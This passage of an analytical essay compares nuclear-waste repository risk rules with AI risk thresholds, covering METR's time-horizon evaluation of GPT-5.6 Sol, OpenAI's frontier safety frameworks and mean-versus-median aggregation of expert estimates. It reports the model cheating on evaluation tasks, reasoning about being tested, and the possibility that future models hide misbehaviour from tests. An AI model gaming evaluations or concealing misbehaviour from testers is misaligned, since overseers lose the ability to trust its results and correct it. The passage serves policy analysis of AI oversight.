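| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5–40 | Below | Below |
| Attempt discarded | 71 | 13–11,400 | Above | Below |
| Counts as success | Over 270 | None given | Above | Above |

At either cutoff, the verdict depends on how METR scores the cheating. Using the upper end of the interval removes the disagreement at 30 hours, because 40 and 11,400 hours are both above that cutoff and the last estimate already was. The disagreement remains at 100 hours. If cheating counts as failure, the interval ends at 40 hours and the model seems safely below the cutoff, but under the other two treatments it could be above.

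The interval of 5 to 40 hours also excludes both of the other estimates. An interval calculated under one scoring method can't include the effect of choosing a different method, just as WIPP's confidence intervals left out the effect of changing the inputs. Discarding the cheating attempts gives an interval whose upper end is almost 900 times its lower end, because it leaves METR without data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR's interval for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, less than a fivefold range.

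Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly and gives an estimate of 11 hours, while counting it as a success assumes that it could have and gives more than 270. The true value probably lies between them. How to count cheating also depends on the threshold's purpose. For automated research, the question is whether the model can do the work, but for cyberattacks, an exploit against the test environment may itself be evidence of the relevant ability.

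METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its best judgment from all the evidence was still that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The time-horizon test alone could not have ruled out a much more capable model. METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

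In August, OpenAI counted doubt about whether Astra had crossed a threshold as a crossing. The same approach, applied to the time horizon alone, might have led to a different outcome here. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI doesn't define the Critical level of self-improvement by a time horizon, and METR had evidence that pointed the other way. Still, an outsider reading only the phrases "cannot rule out" and "nor do we believe" would struggle to tell how strong the evidence must be in each case.

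METR's independence was also limited. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Evidence that depends on the model

Unlike a salt bed, an AI model might change its behaviour because it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in. METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Zero bad incidents can therefore mean either that the model is safer or that the tests no longer detect misbehaviour, and more tests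 of the same type won't show which is true.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which other safety-critical industries use to make a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that would block a run. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the release of a finished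 model.

### Which risks fall outside the thresholds?

The repository rules let analysts drop events below a stated probability. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI instead tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either immediate or irreversible. Tracked risks have thresholds that trigger safeguards. OpenAI may put risks that don't yet meet the tracking criteria in a research category and work on ways to measure them. In the framework's 2025 version, this category included models that deliberately underperform in tests, models that undermine safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

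OpenAI's criteria require a risk to be measurable, so difficulty in measuring a risk is a reason not to give it a threshold yet. This avoids meaningless thresholds but leaves some of the least understood risks without a fixed trigger. EPA did the opposite at Yucca Mountain, where it prescribed a drilling test because nobody could estimate the probability of drilling.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation of public opinion, although OpenAI describes most of this work as exploratory. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This is incomplete as a risk threshold because OpenAI pairs the size of the harm with the words "foreseeable and material" and not with a probability. Harm spread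 over many small incidents would not meet the figure, however large the total, whereas a mean would include all of it.

OpenAI wrote this document to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to summarise the framework it keeps under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. GovAI reports that company policies like it also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI drew up the tiers in its document itself, whereas DOE has to meet limits that EPA wrote. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, also connects thresholds to an internal decision. When a model reaches an "alert threshold", corporate governance bodies review and approve a response plan.

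Anthropic's policy allows a different exclusion, in which a developer argues that its own model adds little risk because competitors' models already pose the same danger. Anthropic says that it will then also report the absolute risk, analyse the competition, and require its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve the report. EPA similarly compared repositories with unmined uranium ore, but only once, to set a limit that every later assessment had to meet, whereas a developer's comparison with competitors changes whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

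### A limit that is easier to measure

OpenAI is already rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its latest proposal moves further towards capability limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company calls for shared standards with successive capability thresholds, which developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It wants to base them on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ words or word fragments that actually came next, then

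$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity is the geometric mean of the values $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word. A model that gave half the words a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. With millions of test words, the sampling error is tiny compared with METR's intervals.

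With a perplexity threshold, the uncertainty shifts to what the number means. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay on the permitted side of a threshold while its model became much more capable in use. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

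OpenAI proposes basing the test for passing the first threshold on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have proved harder to monitor. It has not said how much monitorability would be enough, and it expects that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

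## What would each repository rule say about an uncertain AI risk estimate?

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish a probability of catastrophe that anyone could compare with a limit, so only invented numbers can show what the repository rules would do with one. Suppose that a regulator asks ten analysts for the yearly probability that AI causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths, and gives each answer equal weight. The answers below describe no real model or panel. They run from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100, and in chances per million they are:

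0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 10, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000

Suppose also that the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 per million.

### Ten answers under each rule

The median is 5.5 per million, midway between the middle values of 1 and 10, so it passes at about one-eighteenth of the limit. The mean is about 1,112 per million, or roughly 1 in 900, and fails at about 11 times the limit. The two highest answers account for 99% of the mean. If the regulator excluded only the answer of 10,000, the mean of the other nine would be 125 and would still fail. If it also excluded the answer of 1,000, the mean of the remaining eight would be about 15 and would pass easily.

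The mean here is about 200 times the median. The dispute over EPA's 2005 proposal was fierce even though its opponents read a ratio of only about three from DOE's graphs.

A rule like WIPP's would add a stricter limit for larger events. For example, the limit could be 1 per million for 10,000 deaths, which keeps WIPP's pattern of a hundredfold lower probability for a tenfold larger release. This example assumes that every analyst considers an event of that size a tenth as likely as one of 1,000 deaths.

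| Statistic (chances per million a year) | 1,000 deaths, limit 100 | 10,000 deaths, limit 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.5 | 0.55 | Passes both |
| Geometric mean | 5.0 | 0.50 | Passes both |
| Mean | 1,112 | 111 | Fails both |
| Mean and median together, as for individual doses at WIPP | 1,112 and 5.5 | 111 and 0.55 | Fails both |

The median's margin shrinks from a factor of 18 to less than 2 between the columns, because the limit falls a hundredfold and the answers only tenfold. Even the median would fail a third limit on the same pattern, 0.01 per million for 100,000 deaths. WIPP's rule has no third limit, so a copy of it would not include that test.

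WIPP's rule also requires 95 percent confidence in the mean. The usual formula for ten independent draws doesn't really apply to the ten analysts' estimates, and it gives an interval from below zero, which is impossible for a probability, to about 3,400 per million. WIPP's 300 curves are random draws from distributions that DOE wrote down, so more runs would approach a definite population mean, whereas the mean of ten analysts depends on whom the regulator invited. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity in the next century. Inviting more people from either camp to such a panel would move the mean and narrow the interval around it without adding any evidence about AI.

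### How much depends on the limit?

The invented limit of 1 in 10,000 has a real counterpart. In a 2024 review of risk limits in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's Health and Safety Commission treats an accident with 1,000 deaths in the transport of dangerous substances as unacceptable at 100 per million a year, or 1 in 10,000, and acceptable at 1 per million. The Swiss environment office's limits for tunnels and fixed installations are 100,000 times lower, at 0.001 and 0.00001 per million.

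The mean of the ten answers is unacceptable under the British figures, and the median falls between the two British limits. All ten answers are unacceptable under the Swiss figures, because even the lowest is ten times too high. Limits for tunnels may not suit a technology that people use everywhere, but the two countries' limits differ by much more than the 200-fold gap between the mean and the median.

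That lends some support to *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, which argues that the details of how AI catastrophe forecasts are distributed matter less to policymakers than how much risk they are willing to accept. The regulator could apply the Swiss limits without settling which statistic to use, but under the British limits the choice between mean and median decides whether the activity is unacceptable or merely in need of improvement.

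### Expected deaths and the cutoff

Yucca Mountain's rule limits a mean dose, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on expected deaths per year. Calculating that figure requires a view on how large an event could get. Suppose that the pattern above continues, so that every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event ten times less likely, until it reaches some largest possible death toll $N$. The expected yearly deaths from events of at least 1,000 are then

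$$1.1 \times \left(1 + \ln\frac{N}{1{,}000}\right)$$

The 1.1 is the mean probability multiplied by 1,000 deaths.

| Largest event that analysts include | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | 3.7 |
| 1 million deaths | 8.8 |
| 8 billion deaths | 18.8 |

Each tenfold increase in the largest event analysts include adds about 2.6 deaths a year, so the total keeps growing until they stop including larger events. A repository has a natural limit, because it can't release more than the waste buried in it.

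A screening cutoff supplies an artificial one. The repositories' cutoff of 1 in 100 million a year is 0.01 per million. Applied to the ten answers, it does almost nothing. Even if the regulator replaced every answer below 1 per million with zero, the mean would fall by about 0.002% and the median would not change. But the repository rules apply the cutoff to events, and with this pattern the largest events are the rarest:

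| Deaths of at least | Median (per million) | Mean (per million) | Kept if screened by the median? | Kept if screened by the mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 1,112 | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.055 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 million | 0.0055 | 1.1 | No | Yes |
| 1 billion | 0.0000055 | 0.0011 | No | No |

Screening by the mean removes every event above about 110 million deaths, and almost a third of the 18.8 expected deaths. Screening by the median removes every event above 550,000 deaths, and nearly two thirds of the expected deaths. Whoever applies the cutoff therefore has to choose a statistic before the main test begins. At Yucca Mountain, a cutoff could exclude at most a remote eruption near one valley, but for AI it could exclude the outcomes that worry people most.

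Analysts can also get a hazard past a limit by dividing it. Three AI hazards at 90 per million would each pass a limit of 100 per million, although together they come to 270. US regulators of rocket launches dealt with this by replacing separate limits of 30 per million for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 per million for all three, as Koessler and colleagues describe. Similarly, five developers who each stay just below a limit would together exceed it.

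### What would a developer gain under each statistic?

Suppose the developer pays for the assessment, as DOE does for the repositories. If the limit applies to the median, the developer has no reason to address the concerns of the analyst who said 1 in 100. Four of the ten analysts could become certain that the event will happen this year, and the median would still be 5.5 per million. If the limit applies to the mean, the developer gains most by addressing that analyst's concerns. If new tests persuaded the analyst to lower the estimate from 10,000 to 100 per million, the mean would fall from 1,112 to 122 per million, nearly within the limit.

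The developer could also try to keep that analyst off the panel. Using the mean gives a worried analyst something close to a veto, since on a panel of ten, any answer above 1,000 puts the mean over the limit even if the other nine say zero. This is less of a problem at WIPP because a bad curve comes with a record of its inputs, which let DOE explain the outlying curve of 2009. An analyst who says "1 in 100" leaves no such record unless the regulator asks for one.

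A single very optimistic analyst can bring the geometric mean under the limit. If the limit were 1 per million, the ten answers would fail, because their geometric mean is 5.0 per million. But if the most optimistic analyst lowered an answer of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion, the geometric mean would fall to 0.8 per million and pass, although no evidence could distinguish those two answers.

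Uncertainty about severity works differently from uncertainty about dates. Suppose an attack has a 100 in a million chance of succeeding each year. If it would kill exactly 1,000 people, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. If it is equally likely to kill 10, 1,000 or 100,000, the median toll of a successful attack is still 1,000, but the expected toll rises to about 3.4 deaths a year. A developer judged on the mean would have a reason to find out which death toll is right.

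With only a limit on the chance of at least 1,000 deaths, the more uncertain estimate would wrongly look safer. The added uncertainty lowers that chance from 100 per million to 67, because one of the three possibilities now falls below 1,000 deaths. But the estimate exceeds WIPP's second limit, because the chance of at least 10,000 deaths rises from zero to 33 per million, and the limit is 1 per million.

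Greater uncertainty about when a risk will occur can help the developer even if the rule uses the mean. For example, a new model might give attackers an advantage for one year, until defenders catch up, and the chance of a 1,000-death attack in that year might be 1,000 per million. If analysts know which year it will be, the risk in that year is ten times the limit. If they know only that it is equally likely to be any of the next 20 years, the risk in each year is 50 per million, and the developer passes in all of them. This is called risk dilution. A regulator could prevent it by testing the worst year in each scenario, as the mean of the peaks would have done at Yucca Mountain.

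The length of the test period also creates a loophole. Koessler and colleagues suggest that counting harm over 12 months might suit the business cycle, but they point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, in which case the harm would occur after the period had ended.

Their paper also warns that any risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, which the uncertainty of the process can help them hide. One remedy it suggests is to split a risk into steps and have a different assessor judge each one. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, then acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the material. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily manipulate the overall estimate.

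This protects against bias, but it can lower the answer by accident. Suppose an optimist gives each of the five steps a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each 90%. Multiplying the steps gives 0.001% for the optimist and 59% for the pessimist, with a mean of about 30%. If the regulator instead averages the two views at each step and then multiplies, it gets 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The second method assumes that a mistake by the pessimist at one step is unrelated to a mistake at the next, which is unlikely if the two disagree because they have different pictures of how attackers work.

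### The argument over averaging AI risk

A similar calculation led to the best-developed dispute about means in AI risk. Bates's 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argued that "means are misleading" when uncertain probabilities multiply together. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% once highly capable AI had been built. The fund had said that an estimate such as 3% would greatly change its plans.

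Bates took a six-step chain to catastrophe from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith. The steps included whether safe systems would be harder to build than unsafe ones, and whether a power-seeking system would disempower humanity. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step. A computer then built 5,000 chains by drawing each step's probability at random from the respondents' answers, so one chain could combine answers from six people.

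About half of the chains gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates summarised them with the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean and converts the result back into a probability. This gave 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean of the same chains was 9.7%. If the fund's 3% had been a legal limit, the risk estimate would have met it using the geometric mean of odds but exceeded it using the arithmetic mean.

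Readers objected that the 1.6% can't be the probability of catastrophe. They were right, because the essay's own results include a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, which alone contributes at least 2.5%. Someone who must bet once on whether the catastrophe happens should use the arithmetic mean because, as EPA's critics argued in 2005, it is the only one of these figures that can be multiplied by the size of the harm to get the expected harm.

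The other main objection concerned the mixing of respondents. A person who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about others, and drawing each answer separately breaks that link. Bates called this the strongest argument against the method, and checked it by multiplying each respondent's own answers together:

| How the answers were combined | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
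|---|---|---|
| Mixed across respondents | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Keeping the answers together raises either figure by less than a factor of two, while the choice of mean changes the result by a factor of six or seven. Several readers also thought that a chain of six necessary steps lowers the final estimate whatever people believe. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would also get 1.6%. A developer whose estimate had to meet a limit could exploit this by adding steps.

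Bates cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread. If the world is probably either quite safe or very dangerous, a plan for a middling risk suits neither case, and money spent on finding out which world we live in could be worth a great deal. This argument is sound, and it matches the distinction repository analysts draw between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. A spread that comes from ignorance is a reason for more study before anyone buries the waste or releases the model, but it does not justify passing a limit in the meantime.

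The geometric mean has better support as a way of combining forecasts than as a measure of risk. On resolved questions, such as geopolitical ones, the geometric mean of odds has tended to score better than the arithmetic mean. It also responds to a well-informed person's confidence. If an insider lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001% while an outsider stays at 10%, the geometric mean of odds falls from about 1% to about 0.1%, but the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%.

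The choice of mean seems to depend on what the estimates are. If they come from rival models of the world and at most one can be right, the arithmetic mean is correct. Repository analysts treat their realizations this way, each of which is a complete description of the site. If the estimates come from people who have each weighed all the evidence they could find, the geometric mean may summarise that evidence better. Either way, the regulator ends up with one probability, and EPA's health argument applies to how the regulator uses that probability, not to how it combines the ten opinions.

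If a panel's answers differ by a factor of a million, the panel looks more like a set of rival models, which would favour the arithmetic mean. But we can't use the scored forecasts to confirm this for AI catastrophe, because nobody has a collection of resolved questions about events with a one-in-a-million chance each year.

### Where the repository comparison fails

Yucca Mountain's rocks are 10 to 12 million years old, so volcanologists could at least argue from past eruptions, but their published rates differed by a factor of about 60. Experience will correct the AI estimates very slowly. Ten years without an event would slightly reduce the credibility of the analysts who gave high answers, and reweighting the ten answers to reflect that would lower the mean by about 8%. After a century without an event, the mean would still be five times the limit. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1,000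 per million at 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 years without an event, with the technology unchanged.

An AI model does not stay the same for three months, whereas the salt at WIPP is the same each time EPA recertifies the site, every five years. OpenAI changed its judgment of Astra's cyber abilities within three and a half weeks. A review on the scale of EPA's would finish after developers had replaced the model. Estimates can also change when the thing being assessed does not. DOE's revisions lowered the calculated peak dose at Yucca Mountain about 245-fold in eight years.

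Unlike rock, people also respond to safeguards. Attackers look for the weakest point in the defences, so their chance of success depends on that point, which can change from month to month. The closest equivalent for a repository is someone who drills into the site in the future, but that person isn't trying to reach the waste.

Because of these differences, some parts of the repository rules can't be carried over to AI. Applying WIPP's 300 curves and confidence interval to an expert panel's estimates would make them look more precise than they are. The cutoff of 1 in 100 million a year is based partly on what can be learned from a geological record, and AI has no such record.

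One lesson that holds up better is to choose the statistic before anyone sees the estimate. In 2005, EPA's critics suspected that it had chosen the median because the site could pass by that measure. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue for setting risk limits in advance, so that companies can't decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. While estimates remain this unreliable, they would use such limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, much as NRC uses safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

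That approach still requires a choice between the mean and the median. Suppose each new generation of models multiplies all ten answers by ten. The mean would have first exceeded the limit one generation ago, at 111 per million, and the median would first exceed it two generations from now, at 550. The capability threshold would therefore come three generations later under the median, but the finished threshold would not show which statistic was used.

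EPA's practice of rerunning DOE's model with its own inputs also carries over to AI in principle, but it may be harder to do. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about who might attack and how, so neither can produce a full estimate alone.

The prescribed borehole at Yucca Mountain is probably the repository test that fits AI misuse best. DOE has to assume that the drilling happens and count the dose in full. An AI regulator could similarly specify an attacker's skills and money, assume that the attack takes place, and limit how much a model may add to the harm. The million-fold disagreement about how often such attacks happen would then not affect the result. But the regulator would have to revise the prescribed attacker with each generation of models, and the test would not account for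 how many such attackers exist, if any.
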